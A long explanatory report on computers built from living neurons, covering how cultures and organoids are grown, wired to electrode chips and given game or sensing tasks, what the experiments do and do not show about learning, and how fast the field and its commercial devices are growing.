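# Oversight of learning computers built from living neurons

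## What is a computer made of living neurons, and how does it learn?

A biocomputer is a system in which living neurons, connected to electronics, do part of the information processing. The neurons sit on a chip that stimulates them with small electrical pulses and records the pulses they produce in response. An ordinary computer turns information into stimulation and turns the neurons' activity into an output, such as a move in a video game or a guess at a letter of the alphabet. Some researchers and companies hope that such systems will compute with less energy than silicon chips, or learn from less data. Others mainly want to watch brain tissue learn in a dish.

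Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of the field, trace the first prototype to 2000, when researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Other groups then used cultured neurons to steer a simulated animal, a simulated aircraft and a device that drew pictures. Because the neurons had to come out of a dissected brain, this work relied mostly on rodents. Wide attention came in 2022 with DishBrain, a system from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reported that layers of mouse and human neurons had got better at a simplified version of the arcade game Pong within minutes. ("Sentience" in that title means responsiveness to sensory impressions, which is much less than having feelings.)

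### Growing the neurons

The human neurons come from pluripotent stem cells, which can become any cell type of the body. Embryos contain such cells, but a laboratory can also make them by switching on a few genes that return a donor's skin or blood cells to an embryo-like state. These are called induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells. In *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) credit the method to work by Takahashi and Yamanaka in 2006. DishBrain's human cells began as foreskin tissue from newborns. The researchers who made one of the two cell lines used a virus to carry four reprogramming factors into the cells.

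Kagan and colleagues then turned stem cells into neurons in two ways. In the first, they added chemicals that block two of the cells' signalling pathways, which pushes the cells towards becoming cortex, the brain's outer layer. After about a month they moved roughly a million of these cells onto each chip, and widespread firing began around day 80. In the second, they inserted a single gene, NGN2, that drives a stem cell directly towards becoming a neuron, and firing began after two to three and a half weeks.

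Both routes produce a neuronal culture, a flat layer of neurons without brain-like structure. The neurons grow branches and connect with one another, but where they settle is unrelated to the task they will later be given.

A neural organoid is a three-dimensional tissue that organises itself to resemble part of the developing brain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), in *Neural organoids*, describes balls of several million cells, typically the size of a lentil, with features like those of a fetal brain a few months after conception. Researchers can let the stem cells form several brain regions at once or use growth factors to guide them towards one region. An organoid's size is limited because it has no blood vessels. Once it grows beyond a few millimetres, the cells in the middle no longer get nutrients and die.

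An assembloid is two or more organoids fused so that they connect and work together. Researchers built the first ones in 2017 to watch neurons migrate from one region to another, which nobody can observe in a human fetus. For computing, organoids and assembloids offer richer circuitry than flat cultures, but they are harder to reach with electrodes because a flat chip touches only the underside of a ball. Schottlender and colleagues note that flat cultures remain the most widely used material and that engineers are now developing three-dimensional electrode arrays.

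### The machine around the cells

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a sharp change in its voltage that lasts about a millisecond. A microelectrode array is a chip with many tiny electrodes that detect these spikes and can also deliver electrical pulses. DishBrain's chip had about 26,000 electrodes. The system recorded from 1,024 of them at once, 20,000 times a second, but could send separately controlled pulses through only eight. Other platforms have far fewer electrodes. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out access to organoids over the internet, gives each organoid eight in all.

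The cells on the chip need life support. Kagan and colleagues kept their cultures in an incubator at 36°C, with 5% carbon dioxide, 5% oxygen and 80% humidity, and replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days. The cells did not tolerate test sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the wells warmed up and fluid evaporated. Cortical Labs' later machine, the CL1, can change the fluid automatically with a pump.

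Software translates between the task and the cells. Encoding turns facts about the task into pulses, for instance by changing the pulses' frequency or the electrode that delivers them. Decoding turns spikes into an action, usually by counting them in different areas of the chip. The software must also filter out its own pulses, since an electrode can pick one up and register it as a spike. This is easy to get wrong. During pilot tests, Kagan and colleagues found that their filter was failing, and they had to replace it before they could trust the comparison with chips that held no cells.

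### One round of a closed loop

In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes the task, and they receive the result as stimulation. The following example and its numbers are invented to show the steps.

A small robot has to turn towards its charging station. The station's position runs from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and the software encodes it as 4 pulses per second, plus 2 for each step to the right. The station is at 8, so an electrode delivers 20 pulses per second to the neurons. They receive no other information about the station.

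For one second the software counts spikes in two regions of the chip, one for "turn left" and one for "turn right". It compares each count with the region's resting rate, which is 20 spikes a second on the left and 40 on the right. It counts 30 spikes on the left, 1.5 times the resting rate, and 45 on the right, about 1.1 times the resting rate. The robot therefore turns left, away from the station, and the software sends the signal for failure, four seconds of pulses at random times and places. After a right turn, it would have sent a short, regular burst instead.

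Several hundred rounds later the station is at 8 again, and the electrode again delivers 20 pulses per second. Now the left region fires 22 times (1.1) and the right region 60 times (1.5), so the robot turns right. If the improvement holds over many rounds and is more than luck, its cause must be in the tissue, because the encoding and counting rules have not changed and only the tissue lies between them.

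DishBrain worked much like this. The position of the stimulated electrode showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Firing in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses for a tenth of a second, while a miss was followed by four seconds of random pulses.

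Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, put the same chain into a formula:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information about the task, e the encoder, b the biological tissue, d the decoder and y the action. During a trial the settings of e and d stay fixed, while the settings of b, written θ, change from one step to the next according to θ(next) = g(feedback, θ(now)), where g stands for whatever the biology does. θ is shorthand for the state of all the connections and cells at that moment, and nobody can read it out of the tissue. Zhou and colleagues reserve the word "learning" for this change in the tissue and "training" for the optimisation of artificial neural networks, a distinction that much of the literature ignores.

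### Why feedback might change the tissue

Neurons influence one another through connections called synapses, which grow stronger or weaker with use, depending partly on the timing of the neurons' spikes. In one experiment in *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation*, researchers stimulated pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex with pulses five milliseconds apart. One order of the pulses strengthened the response and the reverse order weakened it, while unstimulated pairs did not change. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025) found both short-term and long-term changes of this kind in human neural organoids, and the changes were specific to the input that caused them.

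The tissue can change, but it is harder to say why the change should improve its play, because a dish contains nothing that corresponds to a reward. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, said of organoids in a later experiment that they have "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue."

Kagan and colleagues based their answer on the free energy principle, developed by one of them, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, any self-organising system tends to reduce the gap between the input it predicts and the input it gets, either by revising its predictions or by acting on its surroundings to make the input match them. If misses are followed by unpredictable input and hits by predictable input, patterns of activity that lead to hits should therefore prevail.

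To test this, they varied the feedback. In one condition, silence replaced the random pulses after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In another, the ball bounced on with no feedback. Only the cultures with the full feedback improved over a session, though those with silence did better than those with no feedback. The theory predicts roughly this order, since a random restart is itself a little unpredictable. But firing became more disordered after silence than after random pulses, even though the cultures learned less with silence, which fits the theory less well. The researchers call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

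Kagan and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. Fast, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise whichever connections were just active, while random pulses after a miss break them up. This would not require the neurons to predict anything. Under either explanation, we would expect better play with the standard feedback, so better play does not show which one is right.

### Which part learned?

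Some biocomputers give the tissue no feedback. In reservoir computing, engineers record a neural network's complex response to an input and train only a separate digital readout to interpret it. Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) built such a system, Brainoware, around a brain organoid. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026) describes a more recent one that reads Braille. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over printed Braille letters, and software converted each recording into pulses for a human organoid. The team counted spikes at each of eight electrodes for half a second after each stimulus, then trained a standard classification program to identify the letters from these counts. The program was up to 83% accurate when it combined the responses of three organoids.

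The organoid got no signal about whether a guess was right. All the training took place in the classifier. In such a design, the tissue mixes its inputs in ways that may make them easier for a simple program to separate. Researchers can test whether this helps by giving the classifier the pulses directly, without the organoid. Liu and colleagues made that comparison and found that the three-organoid version handled noisy data better.

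However, a reservoir can change. Cai and colleagues describe theirs as "adaptive", and stimulation can alter synapses even when no one intends it to. A design's label is therefore only a first indication of where its learning happens.

Pole balancing is harder to interpret. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a preprint from the University of California, Santa Cruz, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. Pulses to two neurons signalled the pole's angle, and the firing of two others set the force on the cart. Each attempt ended when the pole tipped past 16 degrees. If recent attempts had gone worse than earlier ones, the system then sent a burst of training pulses to other neurons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, a program that adjusts its choices according to results, selected these neurons, favouring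 pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement.

Two things in this set-up can learn. The algorithm records which pulses help, and the tissue may change in response to them. Training pulses arrived only between attempts to balance the pole, so the algorithm never steered the cart. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), an account of the published version, organoids reached the winning standard 46% of the time with chosen pulses and 4.5% with random ones, so the choice of pulses mattered a great deal. After 45 minutes of rest the organoids had returned to their starting performance, whereas a computer record lasts until someone erases it. The most natural reading is that the skill was in the tissue, even though the software stored the record of how to produce it.

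A rising score can mislead even when the dish's encoder and decoder are fixed. Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-rich gel with no cells in it, improved at Pong. Any claim that neurons learned therefore needs a control without neurons. Zhou and colleagues ran one in a task where cultures had to find food on a simulated grid. Over five episodes, agreement between the signal and the chosen move rose in cultures with the best settings. It barely rose in chips holding only nutrient fluid, or when the researchers scrambled which region stood for which move.

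Those settings, however, came from an automated search through 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength and timing, of which 12 were kept. Some of the adaptation to the task therefore happened during the search, before the trials that counted. In the study, the chosen settings also worked on different cultures, so the result is unlikely to be due merely to a lucky choice of cultures.

Where the learning happens determines what a regulator can inspect. A trained readout is a file that an inspector can copy, freeze and run repeatedly. Altered tissue has no such file and can keep changing during the inspection, so a test result from the morning may not describe it in the afternoon. Training the tissue also means altering living human material, which raises questions that training a classifier does not.

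### What the field calls itself

The two most common names come from different laboratories. Kagan and colleagues introduced "synthetic biological intelligence" for what DishBrain displayed, and Cortical Labs' researchers still use it. "Organoid intelligence" is used by a community in which Lena Smirnova's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has been prominent. The community aims "to harness the innate biological capabilities of brain organoids for biocomputing and synthetic ...", according to *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*.

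Researchers do not agree on the boundaries between the field's terms. Patel and colleagues, some of whom work at Cortical Labs, treat organoid intelligence as a branch of synthetic biological intelligence. Schottlender and colleagues limit synthetic biological intelligence to closed-loop systems, which would exclude the Braille reader although it runs on living human neurons. They call the wider group "wetware computing." "Biocomputing" is broader still, because engineers also use it for computation with DNA and enzymes. Liu and colleagues mistakenly call DishBrain's flat culture an organoid. Some people who train organoids do not want to build computers. David Haussler, a senior member of the Santa Cruz team, said its goal was brain research and the treatment of disease, and that replacing robot controllers with brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were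 human.

Existing rules fit a device like this poorly. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that laboratories make from human cells outside the body, and the foreword to the Nuffield Council's report says neural organoids fall into a "regulatory lacuna". In Australia, DishBrain's ethics statement follows the national codes for human and animal research, but the committee approval it lists is for the work with mice. For the human stem cells, it cites a material transfer agreement, which is a contract between the supplier of the cells and the laboratory that receives them. Laws on AI are mostly aimed at software, and some impose extra duties above a certain amount of training computation, a quantity that has no obvious meaning for a dish of neurons. Biosafety rules cover infection, contamination and escape, and neurons that die within hours of leaving their incubator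 pose little risk of that sort, regardless of what they have learned to do.

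## How well do these systems learn?

Living neurons can get better at a simple task within minutes, but in experiments so far the gains have been modest and have mostly disappeared between sessions. In at least one well-known design, the software would have done about as well without any neurons.

### Pong

The DishBrain study of 2022 included 399 game sessions of 20 minutes each. Human neurons moved the paddle in 138 of them and mouse neurons in 101. The other 160 were controls. In 80, the chip held only nutrient fluid; in 42, a culture moved the paddle but received no information about the ball; and in 38, a program moved the paddle at random.

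Kagan and colleagues counted how often the paddle hit the ball before missing it, and compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. Only the cultures that received the ball's position improved. The human cultures began worse than chips with no cells, so part of their improvement was catching up. They ended ahead of every control group and slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. The researchers suggest that the bad start might be a kind of exploration, or just poor control of the paddle.

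Other measures give a weaker result. The team also counted "long rallies" of more than three hits in a row. Towards the end of a session, the human cultures had more long rallies than the random program, but not significantly more than the chips holding only fluid.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion billion for the human cultures' improvement, which is the probability of seeing so large a change if only chance were at work. A value that small is possible only if each session counts as a separate observation. But the 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than sessions from 138 different cultures would.

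Still, two checks make it hard to dismiss the effect. Human kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement on the same chips. The random program moved the paddle more than the cultures did and played no better, so paddle movement alone does not explain the hits. The main gap, which Kagan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the control groups received different patterns of stimulation than the playing cultures did. They propose an experiment in which the cultures receive pulses unrelated to the game.

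The team had cultures play three sessions a day for three days to see whether the skill accumulated. The cultures did not improve significantly from one day to the next, and they seemed to start learning afresh each time. Kagan and colleagues think this is to be expected of cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory.

### Speech and Braille

In 2023, Cai and colleagues described Brainoware, a reservoir computer that uses a human brain organoid. Its software converted 240 recordings of Japanese vowels, spoken by eight men, into pulses for the organoid, and a digital readout used the organoid's responses to identify the speaker. Accuracy rose from about 51% to about 78% over two days of training. The organoid received no feedback on whether the answers were right, so the researchers called this unsupervised learning. When they gave organoids a drug that blocks changes in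 synapses, the improvement disappeared.

That drug control is good evidence that the tissue changed, but weaker evidence that it learned to recognise speakers. Software still identified the speakers, and repeated exposure may simply have made the organoid's responses more distinct from one another, which would help the software with any task.

The Braille study from the University of Bristol has a better comparison, and it shows little or no benefit from using organoids. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings, ten for each of the 26 letters at each of five pressing depths. The classifier identified about 61% of the letters correctly from the responses of one organoid and 83% from the responses of three, compared with under 4% for guessing. The same kind of classifier got 82% when given the pulse settings directly, without any organoid.

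The software that turned touch into pulses had already done nearly all of the useful processing. Passing the pulses through one organoid lost much of the information, and the classifier needed three organoids to do as well as it would have without any.

The organoids did better only when the data were noisy. With one kind of random noise, the three-organoid system stayed at 83% while the direct version fell to 55%. With another kind, which makes some values three times too large, the scores were 68% and 65%. But the researchers added the noise to the organoids' spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the test shows that a classifier copes better when it has three sets of readings of the same letter, not that living tissue can clean up a noisy signal. A fairer digital comparison would use three copies of the pulse settings, each with its own noise.

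None of this counts against the study on its own terms. The paper describes it as a study of encoding and decoding, and states that it is not a direct test of learning.

### Balancing a pole

The pole-balancing experiment from Santa Cruz is the most ambitious recent attempt to train an organoid. Robbins and colleagues ran 38 experiments on 16 mouse organoids, with more than 125 hours of recording. They trained the organoids in 15-minute cycles and called a cycle proficient if the 90th-percentile balancing time was longer than about 20 seconds. They took that threshold from the top 1% of results by the best random computer controller. The 2024 preprint reported the following results.

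| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Chosen by the algorithm, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The published figures of 46% and 4.5%, a tenfold difference, most closely match the last row and the second, which come from differently organised experiments. When the researchers alternated the conditions within an experiment, the difference was about fivefold (22.8% against 4.4%). The last row may be so much higher because training was uninterrupted. Differences between organoids may also contribute, since the strength of an organoid's connections before training predicted a good part of its later performance (R² = 0.45 across 30 experiments).

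The comparison has a second problem. The random pulses went to five neurons in random order, to match earlier studies, while the algorithm stimulated only two neurons at a time. If stimulating pairs works better than stimulating groups of five, some of the fivefold difference does not come from the algorithm's choices. A control with random pairs would show whether this is the case.

I would expect a real effect to survive that control, though a smaller one... 

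perhaps a much smaller one. What speaks for it is how the control itself changed. In one proficient organoid that the team examined closely, the output early in a cycle had no orderly relation to the pole's angle. Later in the cycle it pushed the cart one way or the other depending on which way the pole leaned, with a smooth transition near the upright. Random drift would not often produce that.

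The same pair of neurons could help at one time and do harm at another, depending on the organoid's state, so the algorithm had to keep updating its estimates. For the same reason, researchers cannot reuse a recipe from one successful session in the next. David Haussler told UC Santa Cruz that lasting improvement would probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps ones that include several of the brain regions animals use for learning.

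### Simulated animals, aircraft and a robot dog

Long before DishBrain, Steve Potter, Thomas DeMarse and their colleagues used cultures of neurons to steer a simulated animal and a simulated aircraft. According to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, the cultures learned to keep the aircraft stable over time.

Steering is weak evidence of learning, however. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a 2008 paper, notes that some earlier simulated animals avoided obstacles or followed objects "deterministically and without learning". For example, a culture might reliably fire more on the left of the chip when an electrode on the left stimulates it. If an engineer uses that electrode to signal an obstacle on the left, and makes left-hand firing turn the machine right, the machine will avoid obstacles from the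 first day and keep avoiding them in the same way until the cells die. The neurons turn the stimulus into a steering signal, but their response to it never has to change.

Decoders can also help. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a 2025 review, describes some that convert firing rates directly into wheel speeds and others that set the wheels according to the error between the culture's output and a target. In the second kind, the software does some of the correction.

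In *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* (2025), researchers connected a four-legged robot to human brain organoids on a graphene surface, which lets light stimulate the cells. When the robot's laser sensor detected an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, the system delivered a predefined pattern of light to the organoid, whose activity then fed into the control of the robot. This closed loop is impressive engineering, but the organoid received little more than a yes or no, because the robot's own sensor had already found the obstacle and the light pattern was the same each time.

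In *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) reserve their term for systems that meet three conditions in the same loop: the tissue's activity changes something that an AI program has learned, the program influences the tissue, and both adapt measurably over time. A fixed decoder or a fixed pattern of stimulation disqualifies a system. The robot dog's fixed light pattern would be enough to rule it out. The pole-balancing system comes much closer because its algorithm and its organoid both adapt. But the organoid's adaptation disappears within an hour, so whether the system qualifies depends on how long an adaptation has to last.

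### Tired tissue and uneven tissue

A change in a culture's behaviour can be caused by fatigue rather than learning. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, using three organoids on chips with 4,096 electrodes. They gave two organoids ten strong pulses a day, thirty seconds apart, on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The third received no pulses until day 7.

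On day 7, about 93% of the electrodes under the third organoid picked up a response, compared with 9.5% and 12% under the other two. The three organoids were the same age, so ageing is unlikely to explain the difference. Earlier work had shown that repeated stimulation changes organoids, but without an unstimulated organoid of the same age for comparison, nobody could tell the effect from normal development.

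The two tired organoids still responded strongly to the first pulse of each day, but they could no longer keep up that response over the later pulses. In one of them, the first response fell only from about 50,000 extra spikes on day 1 to 37,000 on day 7, while the average over all ten pulses fell from 32,000 to 8,500. The researchers suggest that the causes may include synapses running out of the chemical they release, neurons reducing their own sensitivity, and damage from too much firing.

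The study used only three organoids, one of them a control. One of the two stimulated organoids responded erratically, at 42%, 72%, 14%, 100% and 12% of the electrodes on successive test days. The pulses were also strong, nominally five times the current of the strongest in the Braille study, and gentler stimulation might tire the cells less. Even so, the result is a concern for anyone who trains organoids with pulses day after day. If the response fades faster on one side of a chip than on the other, a paddle or a cart will start to move differently, and the score may rise or fall without any learning.

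Cultures also differ from the start. Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, recorded the spontaneous activity of more than 500 cultures of mouse neurons, all prepared in the same way, and sorted them into four types by how much the neurons fired together. In 7% of the cultures the firing had no common rhythm, in 17% nearly all of it came in sharp, regular bursts, and the rest lay in between. The team used the cultures as reservoirs to recognise ten patterns of light flashes. After an hour of training the readout, the best type averaged about 80% accuracy, while the cultures without a common rhythm did poorly.

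In DishBrain the differences between cultures mattered just as much. Cultures whose activity was too lopsided between the two halves that moved the paddle never played better than the controls. A study that reports only its best cultures, or discards the poor ones early, can therefore greatly overstate how well these systems learn. Robbins and colleagues, for example, chose a new set of neurons whenever an organoid failed to balance the pole for ten seconds in its first cycle. That is a sensible way to build a working system, but it means the percentages in their table describe organoids with a promising set of neurons.

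### What can be copied

Kim and colleagues also measured how long a trained readout stays useful. They stopped updating it after the hour of training, then tested the cultures repeatedly for twelve hours. Accuracy began to fall after one or two hours. By about four hours, the responses to different patterns had become so similar that the readout could no longer separate them. The software had not changed, but the tissue had drifted from its state during training.

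A faint, regular background light slowed the drift. It kept the neurons' bursts in step with the incoming patterns, and the readout stayed above 60% accuracy for about six hours, around three and a half times as long as before. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to fast flashes, and the researchers do not think a better algorithm can solve this.

They then copied the readout from a fully trained "expert" culture to a "student" culture of the same type. The two cultures represent the same flash pattern differently, so the readout would not work directly on the student's activity. The team therefore showed the student a small number of patterns and calculated a transformation, T, that maps its activity onto the expert's. If W is the expert's readout, the student's readout is T⁻¹W. After further training on the student's own data, the copied readout overtook the best result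 of training from scratch within about ten minutes and was about 20% ahead after an hour.

The technique that Kim and colleagues call "knowledge transplant" transfers only the digital readout, which holds knowledge of how to read neurons. It cannot transfer a skill that lies in the tissue itself, so when a culture trained in a closed loop dies, its training is lost.

### Against reinforcement learning

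The field's boldest claim is that neurons learn from less experience than software does. The direct evidence is *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), which compares how mouse and human DishBrain cultures and three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms play a simplified Pong. The algorithms (Deep Q-Network, Advantage Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization) use artificial neural networks. When they were limited to the number of games a culture can play in real time, the cultures did better on several measures of play.

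That finding about learning from few examples is real but limited. The cells have to play in real time, while a computer can play thousands of simulated games in the time a culture needs for a few dozen. Learning from few examples matters when each one is hard to get, as with a physical robot, but a computer can easily simulate more games of Pong. The three algorithms are also general-purpose methods that start from random settings and usually train on very many games. Other algorithms are designed to learn from little data, and a single hand-written rule that moves the paddle towards the ball needs no games at all.

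The number of games also depends on where one starts counting. Before the main DishBrain experiments, Kagan and colleagues ran three rounds of pilot studies, with 272 sessions using mouse cells and 579 using human cells. Between rounds they changed how the pulses conveyed the ball's position, and the cultures' play improved as a result. No single culture benefited from all that experience, but the interface did. (Programmers tune the settings of their algorithms as well, so a fair count would include the trial runs on both sides.)

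Retention makes the biggest difference when comparing cultures with artificial networks. An artificial network keeps its settings between sessions, so its experience accumulates, while a culture that relearns the game each time still has roughly one session of experience after ten. A culture's advantage in the first 20 minutes may well be gone by the second day.

The tasks are also very simple compared with what conventional computers can do. A control formula with four fixed numbers can balance a simulated pole indefinitely, whereas the proficiency standard for the organoids was about 20 seconds. AI models running on ordinary chips in late 2026 write and test software over many hours and prove theorems that had been open for decades. The biocomputing experiments show no measurable progress toward such abilities, since no one has yet found out how performance grows with more neurons or training.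 Patel and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from Cortical Labs, accept that even neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in silicon, are currently more scalable and robust than living tissue.

The other common argument for living neurons is that they use less energy. Barros and colleagues point out that any estimate of the saving has to count the energy used to keep the cells alive, record from them, stimulate them and run the computers around them. They also say that no one has yet reliably demonstrated resilience, another supposed strength of living networks, in systems that combine tissue with AI.

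### A test for learning that lasts

Researchers have shown that feedback can improve performance over minutes in flat cultures of mouse and human neurons and in mouse organoids, and that a trained readout can extract useful signals from human organoids. Claims that these systems retain skills, learn better than the best software, or use less energy for a given task remain unproven. None of the experiments described here showed a skill that lasted through a night in the incubator.

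The tissue can carry traces of the past from one day to the next, as the tired organoids did. It is hard to show that such a trace is a skill, and a good test would combine controls that already exist separately.

A test of learning could use several batches of cultures and train half of them on Pong with the usual arrangement, where activity in region A moves the paddle up and activity in region B moves it down. The other half would train with the two regions swapped. Each trained culture would have a partner of the same age that receives the same pulses, recorded from the trained culture's session, so the partner's own activity would not affect the stimulation. This is the missing control that Kagan and colleagues proposed. A third group would receive no stimulation, like the third organoid in the study by Nadimi and colleagues.

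Researchers should then leave all the cultures alone for 24 hours. Afterwards, every culture should play for a few minutes under both arrangements, in random order. The cultures should receive the ball's position but no signal after hits and misses, since they could otherwise relearn the game during the test. Fatigue or drift might change how well a culture plays Pong in general, but neither should make it better specifically at the arrangement on which it trained. If the trained cultures play better under their own arrangement than under the swapped one, and their partners do not, the skill has lasted a day. The analysis should count each culture once, however many sessions it played.

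A failure would also be informative if the researchers then switched the feedback back on. Cultures that had forgotten everything should need as long to improve as they did the first time. If they need only half as long, they have retained something from the first day.

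## How fast are they growing in size, lifespan and commercial use?

Researchers are growing brain organoids that are more complex and live far longer than those of a few years ago, while companies are putting fewer neurons on each chip and selling access to more chips.

### Neurons, size and joined regions

The largest human neural organoids contain one to two million neurons, roughly as many as a bee's brain, while a human brain has nearly 90 billion. These figures come from *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California in November 2025.

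Without blood vessels, an organoid gets its oxygen only from the surrounding fluid, and the outer cells use it up on the way in. The simplest model treats the organoid as a ball in which all cells consume oxygen at the same rate. Some oxygen then reaches the centre only if the radius is smaller than

R = √(6DC/q)

where D measures how easily oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface and q is the rate at which the cells consume it. Because of the square root, four times as much oxygen at the surface only doubles the largest possible radius. Neurons that fire more also consume more, so a busier organoid has a lower limit. In practice the core starts to die at a diameter of 3 to 4 millimetres, according to the 2024 review *In vitro human cell culture models in a bench‐to‐bedside approach to epilepsy*.

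Many laboratories use spinning bioreactors, which keep fresh fluid moving past the organoid. This keeps the oxygen concentration at its surface high, but oxygen still has to cross the same distance inside the tissue. Blood vessels would shorten that distance. Researchers have tried fusing brain organoids with small balls of vessel-forming cells, and switching on ETV2, a gene that steers cells towards forming vessels, inside the organoid. Vessels in a dish also need a pump to move fluid through them. Transplanting the organoid into an animal's brain provides both vessels and a pump, and such transplants have survived for years, but the result is an animal with human neurons rather than a device on a chip.

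If vascularisation worked, organoids could contain many more neurons. Doubling an organoid's diameter at the same density would give it eight times as many, or roughly 8 to 16 million.

Assembloids offer a way around the oxygen limit because each fused organoid keeps most of its own surface. Most join two to four types of organoid. Signals from stimulating one part can travel through the others in sequence, as they would along a pathway in a brain. Presenters at Asilomar saw no technical obstacle to joining more.

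Cortical Labs has instead made its cultures smaller. In an interview, Frazis's *Living computers* (2026), the company's founder Hon Weng Chong said that the first Pong experiments used close to 800,000 neurons per chip because nobody knew whether the idea would work. The company now typically uses about 200,000. Smaller cultures are cheaper and easier to understand and reproduce.

Extra neurons would also be of limited use with the present electronics. The chip that Chong showed has 64 electrodes, about one for every 3,000 neurons, and he said that the company interacts with only a small portion of the culture. Its engineers are instead testing tiny wells and channels that control where the neurons connect, and the company plans a successor with more electrodes. The engineers have also begun to link devices. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson,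 2026) describes HIVE, a system that connects 15 units. At the usual count per unit, it has about 3 million neurons in 15 separate dishes.

News reports differ on how many neurons the current device, the CL1, contains. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives 800,000, and Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) implies the same number per unit. Other reports give 200,000. Neither Cortical Labs' product page nor the Singapore partners' announcements give a count, but according to Chong, the 800,000 figure comes from the 2022 experiments, which explains the conflict. A rack of 20 units would therefore hold about 4 million neurons, unless the Singapore laboratory, which grows its own cells, uses a denser culture.

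The partners' announcements are also confusing because they refer to "brain-like organoids", whereas Chong described the cultures in the CL1 as two-dimensional or slightly layered and contrasted them with organoids.

### Lifespan

The record for keeping a human brain organoid alive was 694 days in 2021. In August 2026 Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard described organoids more than five years old in the Nature paper *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*. According to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*, the team examined 34 organoids at eight points between six months and five years. The organoids' gene activity and the chemical marks that accumulate on DNA with age changed on roughly the same schedule as in a developing human brain, including the first years after birth.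 The laboratory kept some organoids for seven years.

The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the neurons' signals began to fade at about one year, while support cells called astrocytes proved more durable. The team therefore moved a new set of organoids, at 70 days old, into a fluid with less glucose and with salt concentrations closer to those in the brain. At one year, all the organoids in the new fluid were firing in vigorous bursts, while none in the old fluid were. The team recorded this activity for two years, which matters more for computing than the organoids' five-year survival.

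Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who was not part of the study, called five-year cultures impractical. Arlotta agrees that nobody should have to wait that long, and wants to speed up maturation. She also expects a limit to how far organoids can develop. In Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*, she says they lack the blood vessels, large-scale architecture and sensory input that drive development in a real brain.

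Commercial devices run for much shorter periods. In *Introducing the CL1*, Cortical Labs promises neurons that live for up to six months. According to *FinalSpark Neuroplatform*, a web guide to the Swiss company's service, FinalSpark's organoids live for about 100 days, and the target is more than 200.

Neurons do not divide, so a culture cannot replace the ones it loses. They also die if the acidity of the fluid around them changes even slightly, and the ammonia and carbon dioxide they produce change it. The CL1 therefore pumps the fluid past a filter that lets glucose and waste through but holds back the large proteins the cells need. Chong said that cultures with several cell types, including the glial cells that support neurons, live longer and learn better. Growing a replacement culture is slow, as the neurons that Zhou and colleagues used took about 90 days to mature.

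Longer-lived cultures would lower replacement costs and give researchers time to find out whether older tissue remembers better. A longer life alone would not make these systems more capable, since the cultures tested so far lose their skills between sessions.

### Devices for sale and for rent

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025. *You Can Now Buy a Computer Made of Human Brain Cells* (Blackwell, 2026) reports that a unit costs 35,000 dollars, or 20,000 as part of a rack of 30. Most buyers need a laboratory that can culture neurons. Others can rent a unit in the company's own facility for about 300 dollars a week and program it in Python from a web browser. *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (DataCentreNews UK, 2026) reports that by April 2026 this service, Cortical Cloud, was open to the public and the Melbourne facility was running 120 units.

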